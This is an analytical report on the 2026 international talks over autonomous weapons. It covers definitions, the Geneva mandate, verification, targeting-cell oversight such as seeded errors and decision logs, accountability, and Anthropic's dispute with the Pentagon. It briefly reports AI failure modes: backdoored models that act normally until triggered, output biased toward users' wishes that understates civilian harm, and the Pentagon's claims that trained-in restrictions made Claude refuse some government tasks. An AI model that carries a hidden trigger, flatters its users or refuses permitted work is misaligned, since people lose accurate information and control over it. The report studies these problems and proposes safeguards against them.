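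Shortly before the group adopted the report, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record how members understood the final definition. According to a United Nations transcript, he said that the definition does not depend on a system's main function or the purpose it was designed for, so a company could not avoid it by calling its weapon a surveillance drone. He also distinguished a class of targets, such as rocket trucks in general, from a specific group that the attackers themselves have identified, such as one formation of tanks. The definition covers a weapon that selects its own targets within a class, but seems to exclude one sent against a known formation. US policy would similarly count the second weapon as semi-autonomous.

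The chair described the report to a preparatory meeting the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that users comply with the laws of war. Italy's delegate said that people may exercise this control directly or indirectly. Türkiye said before the report was adopted that the wording does not require constant direct control, and that a weapon may act alone within limits a person authorised earlier. On that reading, a commander who gives the truck-hunting drone an area and a time limit may have exercised enough control. The report therefore does not settle the old dispute over whether a decision made before launch can count as control over a later strike.

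The report is less clear about what it would prohibit. France told the preparatory meeting that the report contains clear prohibitions, while Cuba complained that the group had deleted some. Brazil offered a partial explanation, saying that earlier drafts had clear language on prohibitions, but the final version diluted it and failed to recognise the existing ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit. The remaining prohibitions seem mostly to repeat existing bans on weapons under the laws of war.

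For autonomous weapons that remain legal, the report lists measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life. It also refers to legal reviews and accountability, and requires that people be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. The table compares the ICRC's description of the July 2026 draft with delegates' accounts of the adopted text.

| Subject | July draft | Adopted report |
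|---|---|---|
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Bans their use | Does not recognise this ban, according to Brazil |
| Predictability, reliability and traceability | Requires all three | Drops the references, according to Brazil and Cuba |
| Human judgment and control | Requires them and lists four practical measures | Requires them, but lacks some practical guidance, according to Panama |

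Some of this wording had disappeared before. In January, participants pointed out that the draft lacked agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The language had returned by July but was missing again in September. Austria said a few delegations had demanded major changes at the last minute.

In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained why he had deleted a paragraph. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, but "should" might have made existing legal duties look optional. He found no word that worked for both sides, so he removed the whole paragraph, which Austria said had dealt with manufacturing, among other issues.

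Two states could accept the same sentence in the report and still disagree about what it obliges them to do. Türkiye stated that the word "must" in the report only reflects duties that each state already has. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, so it does not accept that the report obliges it to conduct the legal reviews that the protocol requires.

### What the ICRC wanted to add

The ICRC thought the July draft was a good enough basis for a treaty, but proposed two new rules in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Neither rule appears in the chair's summary of the adopted report.

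One rule would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by being present or coming close, or whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire these weapons. The rule would forbid attacks like the reported drone test near Bakhmut, but it would not protect the crew of a rocket truck from a weapon whose target profile represents the truck.

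The other rule would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries troops. The bus is a lawful target while it is used that way, but a weapon that recognises buses cannot detect when that use has ended. Under this rule, an autonomous drone could attack purpose-built rocket launchers, but not farm lorries that fighters had borrowed to carry rockets. The borrowed lorries can also be lawful targets, but an armed force would have to send a person or a piloted drone to attack them.

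The limit to objects that are military by nature appeared in earlier versions of the chair's draft but had been removed by July. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026).

### What each side wanted from the Review Conference

The experts' report left the next step to the convention's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations. States had described their preferences at the September preparatory meeting and the expert group's final session.

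| State | What it wanted next |
|---|---|
| Austria, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand | A mandate to negotiate, with Brazil and New Zealand explicitly favouring a binding text |
| France | Preferably a mandate to negotiate, but it would accept another that won consensus |
| Britain | A new mandate with broad support, within the CCW |
| China | A "mutually acceptable" mandate agreed by consensus |
| India | More time to deliberate and to compare national practice |
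| United States | Several years, more sessions and specialist subgroups |
| Russia | More discussion, with no new restrictions or bans |
| Türkiye | No step towards a binding treaty |

China's brief statement supported further development of rules under the convention, as China has for years, but did not say whether the next text should be binding, which left China free to accept almost any outcome. The Europeans were divided. Austria, Belgium and Ireland pushed hardest for a treaty, while France and Germany were more willing to compromise. In October, 50 states including France, Germany and Italy called for a strict negotiating mandate, but Britain did not join them, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. The 50 states proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027, two and a half times the expert group's yearly total, to produce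 a draft protocol.

The United States gave practical reasons for a longer process. Its delegate said the experts had run out of time to agree on how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, or on when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. The United States also wanted states to exchange information voluntarily about how they carry out their legal duties. The question about modified weapons is serious because a software update can change which objects a drone attacks. At the conference, the United States favoured a voluntary final text, according to the legal news site Jurist. But the problems its delegate raised do not show that the text should be voluntary.

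### Five days in Geneva

On the first day of the conference, a dispute about observers' rights disrupted the talks and Russia blocked the agenda, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia was still holding up the talks on the Friday afternoon when they were due to end, Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) reported.

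Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that they wanted to finish within a year. Most delegations supported them, but a majority vote could not pass the proposal. The talks ran through the night and ended shortly before five on Saturday morning.

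The final compromise depended on the choice of one verb. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said some countries had objected to "negotiate" but accepted "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, identifies Russia as the country that refused "negotiate".

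| | Seven-state proposal | US preference | Adopted mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Negotiate | Clarify how existing law applies | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |
| Time | One year | Several years | Two years, 2027 and 2028 |
| Legal form | Binding treaty | Voluntary norms | Undecided |

The adopted mandate is much closer to what the United States had asked for in September than to the seven-state proposal. Russia rejected a word, so the US delegation did not need to. Jurist and several campaign groups nevertheless hold both countries responsible.

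Supporters of the compromise can reasonably point out that the expert group previously had to list possible elements of an instrument and now has to draft one. The Swiss foreign ministry called this a "significant step forward". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was more guarded, describing a glass "half full or half empty", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and the ICRC said it regretted the failure to start negotiations.

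The change of verb may make little difference to the daily work, since diplomats have to negotiate to draft a text by consensus. The larger problem comes in 2028, when the group will recommend whether the text should become a binding protocol. Russia or the United States could block a protocol then as easily as in 2026. A state that wants delay also has less reason to compromise on the wording while the legal form is undecided, because it can agree to strong language and later insist that the text is voluntary.

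### How many states want a treaty

Campaigners and governments cite very different numbers for support, because they count different kinds of commitment.

| States | What they had supported |
|---|---|
| 164 | A General Assembly resolution in 2025 that looks ahead to negotiations |
| 130 | A binding treaty, as counted by Stop Killer Robots |
| 98 | A binding treaty, or openness to negotiating one, counted halfway through the conference |
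| More than 70 | Negotiations based on the experts' draft |
| 50 | A strict mandate to negotiate in 2027 |
| 7 | The formal proposal to start negotiations |

Fewer states support the more definite commitments. Some of the 130 states also had no vote in Geneva because they are not members of the CCW. Only about a dozen states openly oppose a treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots, but they include the United States, Russia and Israel, which make or use many of the weapons in question.

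Support for negotiating grew. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) calls a joint statement by 42 states a highlight of the September 2025 expert talks. By August 2026, more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW members, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Those 66 were just over half of the CCW's members, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority cannot overrule the other members.

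The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so its resolutions show more clearly who has moved.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Opponents included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Russia, Belarus, India |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Russia, Belarus, North Korea |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Russia, United States, Israel |

The most important change was in the United States, which voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions under President Biden and against the 2025 resolution under President Trump. Israel moved from abstaining to opposing in 2025. India opposed the resolution in 2023 and abstained in 2024, while Russia opposed all three.

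The resolutions also became more ambitious, so a state can change its vote without changing its opinion. The 2023 text mainly asked the secretary-general to collect states' views. The 2025 UN General Assembly text calls on CCW members to complete the experts' elements "with a view to future negotiations". Ten months after voting against the 2025 text, the United States joined the consensus on those elements and praised the paragraphs on human judgment. It seems to object more to promising a treaty on human control than to describing that control.

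### Whether existing law is enough

Russia repeated at the preparatory meeting that existing law is enough and that each state should choose its own form of human control. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that the laws of war are meant to prevent. The United States agrees that existing law is enough, according to ThePrint. India worries about stigmatising a new technology and points out that states face different threats.

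Countries that want new rules accept that existing law applies. They argue that the law places duties on people and states, while machines carry out more and more of the decision, which leaves gaps in accountability. In *UNGA 1C80*, the Netherlands asks for clear measures where current law is insufficient, and says these would also help companies know what they may build. Austria fears that without such measures, each country will interpret the law in its own way.

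A simple case shows what divides the negotiating countries. Suppose one army lets a drone search ten square kilometres for an hour, and another lets the same drone search 200 square kilometres for a day. Both drones mistake a farm lorry for a rocket launcher and kill the driver. Both armies say they took all feasible precautions, as the law requires. A court might eventually find that the second army did not, but no existing rule specified how large an area or how long a search its commander could allow.

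Opponents can answer that one limit would not suit every case, since an area of 200 square kilometres may be reasonable over open sea but reckless over farmland. This is a good argument against a single number, but a weaker one against a rule about kinds of target, such as the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that attack people, which would work the same way at sea and on land.

The other main objection is that a treaty would bind only conscientious states. Singapore, which shares the hope for binding rules, said in September that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build and use autonomous weapons stayed out. An army that gives up a useful weapon while its enemy keeps it may also be worse off.

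Experience with landmines supports both sides. In 1997 states that could not get a full ban through the CCW negotiated one outside it. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but more than 160 countries did, and most of them stopped using anti-personnel mines and destroyed their stocks. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty because they wanted mines to defend their borders against Russia.

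States that want a treaty could follow the same route again, or ask the General Assembly to start negotiations by majority vote. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere, saying separate forums would deepen the divisions. Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of members can call a conference to consider a new protocol. Other members could not block the conference by refusing to meet, but it would still have to adopt the protocol the same way states adopted the original convention, by consensus.

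### Weapons that differ only in software

Compliance with even a binding treaty would be hard to verify. As with the drones in Ukraine, a single software setting can determine whether a pilot or the weapon chooses the target, and inspectors cannot see that setting by examining the hardware.

Inspecting a random sample works much better for hardware than for software. Suppose a treaty bans one type of missile, and a state hides 100 of them among 900 permitted ones. Inspectors who examine 50 of the 1,000 at random have a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one. But if the treaty bans a line of code in drones, a state could pass an inspection of all 1,000 of its drones and add the code in an update the next day.

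Inspectors could ask to see a weapon's code, but governments keep it secret because it would help an enemy fool the weapon. Türkiye stated for the record in September that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data. Reading the code might not be enough, because engineers cannot always predict what a trained image classifier will recognise in the field, even after examining it.

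Investigators sometimes find useful evidence after an attack, such as the list of object types that the Ukrainian side said it found in drone wreckage in Zaporizhzhia. A list that included people would be good evidence that a state had broken a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Getting such evidence depends on finding a computer that survived, and using it depends on trusting whoever found it.

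States have accepted rules that they cannot verify. The CCW's 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons has no inspectors, and no army is known to have used such lasers widely. But these lasers had limited military value. Drones that choose their own targets could let an army use many fewer pilots, so states have more reason to cheat and to suspect each other of cheating.

### Voluntary declarations

The United States has preferred voluntary commitments under both recent presidents, though it has become less willing to make them. In February 2023 it proposed a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 countries later endorsed it, but China and Russia did not. The declaration has no inspectors or penalties. Its endorsers agreed to review new weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and keep the ability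 to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They also agreed to train users to avoid automation bias, which the main treaty proposals barely address.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM.

| Summit | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | About 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
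| Seoul, 2024 | About 60 | Endorsed | Declined |
| A Coruña, Spain, 2026 | 35 of 85 countries present | Declined | Declined |

The 2026 text was not binding either. It affirmed that people are responsible for AI weapons and called for clear chains of command, testing and training. The United States had already made similar commitments in its own declaration, so the content alone does not easily explain its refusal. The refusal weakens the argument that voluntary norms are the practical alternative to a treaty, since the two leading military AI powers no longer accept even those.

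### Software that only gives advice

The treaty talks do not cover most of the software described in reports from Gaza and Iran. Lavender and Maven would not count as autonomous weapons under the draft definition because people ordered the strikes, no matter how briefly an officer checked each target.

If a treaty strictly limits drones that choose their own targets, armies could have an incentive to add only nominal human approval. An army could comply by sending each drone's choice to an officer, who approves hundreds an hour by clicking a button. The drones would attack almost the same targets as before, but the army could say that a person approved every strike. To prevent this, negotiators would have to define how much time and information an operator needs for an approval to count as human intervention.

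States have a practical reason to keep advisory software out of the talks on autonomous weapons. Armies use it far more widely than such weapons, and the same program may both plan fuel deliveries and rank targets. Including it would give reluctant governments another reason to block the talks. The US-led declaration, the REAIM texts and the General Assembly's resolution on military AI in general apply to this software, but none of them is binding.

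## Measures for keeping oversight effective

Armed forces can adopt better safeguards without waiting for a treaty. Most of the proposed safeguards cost little compared with the weapons involved. However, there is little direct evidence of how well they work in targeting, and several would not detect an officer who approves everything.

A hypothetical targeting cell makes the measures easier to compare. Five officers each work a ten-hour shift every day. Software sends them 3,000 possible rocket launchers a day, which leaves 60 seconds for each, and they approve 2,940. Of the 3,000, 150 (5 percent) are farm lorries. The commander does not know this and reports, truthfully, that a person approves every strike.

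### Limits on area, time and target type

Limits on where a weapon may search, and for how long, reduce its opportunities to make a mistake. Suppose a drone that hunts truck-mounted rocket launchers mistakes one farm lorry in 1,000 for a launcher. If it searches ten square kilometres for an hour and encounters 20 lorries, it has about a 2 percent chance of misidentifying at least one. If it searches 200 square kilometres for a day, with equally heavy traffic throughout, it encounters 9,600 lorries and will almost certainly misidentify at least one unless it finds a real launcher first. Limiting the drone to tanks would help further, because few civilian vehicles look like tanks.

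The military disadvantage is that targets outside the limits escape, or the force needs more drones and crews to cover the same ground. The case for these limits relies more on calculations like this than on field trials. The limits would do little to improve oversight in the targeting cell, where officers already approve each target, although its commander could restrict the software to terrain where testers had tried it.

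### Review standards and caps

Requiring officers to spend at least three minutes on each recommendation would address hurried review. It would also limit how many recommendations each officer could review, to 200 in ten hours. The cell would have to drop two-thirds of its recommendations or grow from five officers to 15. A force with only a few hundred munitions a day would lose little by dropping them. Because a force under rocket attack might lose a lot, a sensible rule would exempt immediate self-defence.

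Review time alone is a poor standard, because an officer can leave a picture on the screen for three minutes without examining it and then approve the target. A better standard would specify what the officer must check, such as a second source that the software did not use. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, want operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle, but they do not define a careful review. Annett and Giordano would require a person's approval at set escalation thresholds. For example, one threshold could be any target within 300 metres of a house. This takes less work than checking every target equally, but it would miss targets near houses that are not on the map.

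Caps of this kind already exist outside the military. US rules allow a laboratory worker to screen at most 100 cervical smears and similar slides in 24 hours. Finding the right limit for targeting would require testing officers.

### Seeded errors and decision logs

To find out whether officers are checking the recommendations, a supervisor takes pictures of farm lorries from past cases, labels them as launchers and mixes 100 of them into a week's recommendations. The system blocks any strike on these test cases. Reviewing all 100 takes less than two of the cell's 350 working hours that week.

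Suppose the officers reject only four of the 100. If they catch real errors at the same rate, they catch about six of the 150 lorries a day, and the other 54 of their 60 rejections are genuine launchers. About 4.9 percent of the targets they approve are then lorries, compared with 5 percent without any review. Even a test with only 20 errors would be informative, because officers who really catch half of all errors would catch two or fewer in only about one in 5,000 such tests.

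Airports already test screeners with software that adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it. Adding such images may also keep screeners alert, because people often miss things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching simulated luggage missed 7 percent of targets when half the bags contained one, but 30 percent when only one bag in 100 did.

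The worst risk is that someone attacks a seeded target, so the block on such attacks must work even if every officer forgets about the test. Officers might also learn to recognise the test pictures, or start rejecting genuine launchers to be safe.

A log of accepted and rejected recommendations is simpler, though the force must protect it from an enemy who could use it to learn how the cell picks targets. Timestamps reveal more than the cell's 98 percent acceptance rate, which proves nothing by itself. If officers had 60 seconds but made half of their approvals within seven seconds, and opened the original video for one target in 30, they cannot have checked much. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want a readable record of the software's reasoning. That record helps only if it matches how the software reached its answer, so they suggest that the Pentagon require "faithful" reasoning traces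 when it buys these systems.

### Testing, legal review and investigation

Testing before use addresses faults in the software itself, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways list several that ordinary tests could miss. An enemy might corrupt the training data, or tamper with a model so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. A model's output might also be biased toward what users want, for example by underestimating civilian harm when they seem eager to strike. A tester could check for this bias by submitting the same target twice, once with a neutral request and once with an impatient one, and comparing the estimates. Researchers have observed such failures in experiments, but the experiments don't show how often they would occur in military systems.

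Rosen and Anderson-Samways would also treat targeting software as a "means or method of warfare", so that it would need a legal review, as a new weapon does. Lawyers could then ask which objects the software confuses and whether the planned pace leaves time for the precautions the law requires. A large change in each officer's workload should trigger a new review. The main drawback of testing and legal review is delay, which conflicts with Hegseth's 30-day target for new commercial models.

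Investigating incidents afterwards has the strongest record of these measures, because the Vincennes and Patriot inquiries identified specific faults that the armed forces could fix. If investigators examined a random sample of 100 strikes approved by the cell, they would expect to find about five destroyed lorries. The sample should be random because complaints come mostly from places where survivors can reach an official or a journalist. But investigators often cannot visit enemy territory.

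| Measure | Weakness it addresses | Main military cost | Would it expose the cell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on area, time and target type | Too many opportunities for error | Some targets escape | No |
| Minimum review time or a cap | Hurried review | Fewer strikes or more staff | No, officers can wait and then click |
| Decision log | Habits that nobody records | Staff to protect and read it | Probably, from the timestamps |
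| Seeded errors | Deference to the software | Under 1 percent of officers' time | Yes |
| Testing and legal review | Unknown error rates and unsuitable uses | Delay | Only if testers include the officers |
| Investigation of 100 strikes | Mistakes that nobody notices | Investigators and access | Not reliably |

The investigation is unreliable for this purpose because even good officers might let through about two lorries in every 100 strikes, and a sample of 100 is too small to distinguish two from five with confidence. The seeded errors directly measure how well the officers catch errors. The results should also go to someone outside the cell, because its commander may have to approve fewer strikes if the results are bad.

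### Who answers for a wrongful strike

Suppose an officer in the cell approves a strike on a lorry and the driver dies. Under the laws of war, it is a crime to attack a civilian deliberately, and some courts hold that it is also a crime to do so recklessly. An officer who believed the label and followed the cell's routine has probably made an honest mistake.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. The doctrine is hard to apply here because it generally requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and neither the officer's honest mistake nor the software's error is one. A prosecutor would probably do better to examine the commander's own decision to run the cell at a pace that made proper precautions impossible.

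Testing officers with deliberately seeded errors would show commanders how many errors the officers catch. A commander who has read that they catch only four in 100 can no longer claim to have relied on their review, which gives commanders a reason to avoid the test. If the test were compulsory, a commander who skipped it would find it harder to plead ignorance.

The state is responsible for what its forces do even if no individual is guilty, but families can seldom make it pay. In 1996, nearly eight years after the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without accepting legal liability. Compensation is even harder to get from developers. Relatives of people killed on the flight sued companies that had built the ship's Aegis combat system, but in 1992 a US appeals court dismissed the case because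 it arose from combat.

### Whether responsibility falls into a gap

Some philosophers think that autonomous weapons create a gap in responsibility that no legal reform can close. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. In his view, it is unfair to blame programmers who could not predict a learning system's choices or a commander who could not control them, and it is pointless to punish a machine. He concluded that using such weapons is unethical.

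The usual reply is that the commander is responsible because they chose to use the weapon. An artillery officer cannot control where each fragment lands but is still responsible for shelling a village. In the same way, a commander who sends out a drone without knowing how often it mistakes lorries for launchers is responsible for risking other people's lives.

This reply works well for careless commanders, but less well when a commander tested the weapon, set tight limits and still met a failure that nobody foresaw. Ordinary weapons leave the same gap in accountability. In 2015 a US aircraft killed 42 people when it attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, that the crew had mistaken for another building. The military disciplined 16 personnel but charged none with a crime. AI may widen the gap by dividing one mistake among the people who trained the classifier, set the pace and approved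 the target, so that each person's share looks too small to punish.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose making a specific person in the chain of command accountable for each engagement that uses AI to generate targets or recommend lethal force. This would give investigators a starting point. But a junior officer with 60 seconds per target could become a scapegoat, so the accountable person should be someone with the power to slow the targeting cell down.

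### Anthropic's two limits

Suppliers have also tried to limit how armed forces use their products. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, under terms that prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

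Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company limited Claude's use in lethal autonomous warfare because Claude was not reliable enough, and in surveillance because AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also said that the Pentagon makes military decisions, that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and that the company would help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

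The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say over lawful operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception. Few commanders would accept having to make such a call during an operation. Michael also feared that Anthropic could change how Claude behaved, and said one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) connects this claim to media reports about the capture of Venezuela's president in January.

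The Pentagon also denied wanting to do what Anthropic had prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. The two sides may have disagreed more about who could rule out these uses than about the uses themselves. But Parnell's statement probably ruled out fewer weapons than Anthropic's limit did, because a commander's decision to launch a drone could count as human involvement.

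On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened either to designate it a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, writing that "we are very close here".

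Anthropic's limits were a narrow safeguard. They did not cover software that summarises intelligence for officers who then order strikes, so the invented cell could have used Claude without breaking them. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and, according to the court, had no technical means of enforcing the terms. A breach would probably have become known only through a leak or an admission.

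### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, and the company challenged each in a different court.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| The Pentagon's motive | Retaliation for public criticism | Refusal of an essential contract term |
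| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | A hearing afterwards was enough |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could access or alter a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government had dropped its claim that the company could do so, and argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future version. Lin noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before use, and that officials had not explained why those tests would not reveal a problem.

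In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under a broader law. The majority pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had stopped it from doing some government tasks. Lin had examined one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. The D.C. Circuit also held that Anthropic's motives did not matter, because the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny).

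Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets deception and sabotage and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings concern different statutes, so both can stand, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the second. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, the company warns of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court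 will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth's January strategy requires "any lawful use" language in all of the Pentagon's AI contracts. He told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised the same concerns. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. According to a leaked memorandum described by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" reportedly included in that deal was "safety theater". That is a competitor's opinion, and only the wording of the contract could show whether it is fair.

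The contract term "any lawful use" excludes illegal surveillance and war crimes, but it gives little protection against autonomous weapons, because US law and Directive 3000.09 allow them. A company that accepts the term therefore relies on the Pentagon's own reviews to keep its model out of weapons it is unsuitable for.

NSPM-11, Trump's June memorandum on AI in national security, turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without government approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. They can grant waivers of up to a year but must report them to two White House advisers. Breaking Defense notes that a waiver could cover the National Security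 Agency's use of Claude Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

The law firm Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets the termination rule as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The rule's text is less explicit. A supplier may not have the ability to "prevent use" through a contract term it cannot enforce technically, but it might if it trains a model to refuse certain tasks.

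The rule against disabling systems is clearly meant to protect crews, who could die if their missile-defence software stopped working because of a contract dispute. It also prevents a supplier that finds a dangerous fault in a deployed model from withdrawing it on its own. The supplier can warn the Pentagon, but officials decide whether to keep using the model.

### Who should set the limits

The democratic argument against suppliers' limits is strong. Voters can replace a president or a member of Congress, but not the chief executive of an AI company. If each supplier wrote its own rules, an officer might have to remember which program allowed which kind of strike, and a company could change its rules after gaining a new investor or getting bad press. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business,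 but objects to a supplier of critical software keeping control over lawful military uses. An early analysis in Lawfare also described the government's concerns about whether it could rely on the supply of Claude as real, although it considered the designation unlawful.

Anthropic's defenders can answer that it was filling a gap, since Congress has not prohibited autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can rewrite or waive its own directive. A company that knows how its model fails also has good reason to refuse to sell it for work it cannot do safely. If a company risks a label meant for saboteurs by refusing, other suppliers may keep quiet about their products' weaknesses, leaving testers with less information.

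Even if a rule is needed, a supplier is not necessarily the right body to write it. Anthropic's limits lasted only until the Pentagon objected, and the Pentagon had another supplier the same day. In separate essays in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz assess the memorandum, NSPM-11. Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, argues that Congress should set the limits and write the memorandum's main protections into law. Horowitz asks how the United States benefits from losing the technology of one of its leading AI companies.

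The Pentagon could test Amodei's claim about reliability without waiting for Congress, by checking whether Claude can tell launchers from lorries well enough to select targets. If Claude cannot, the department should keep it out of autonomous weapons even if the contract allows that use, and should test any replacement the same way.
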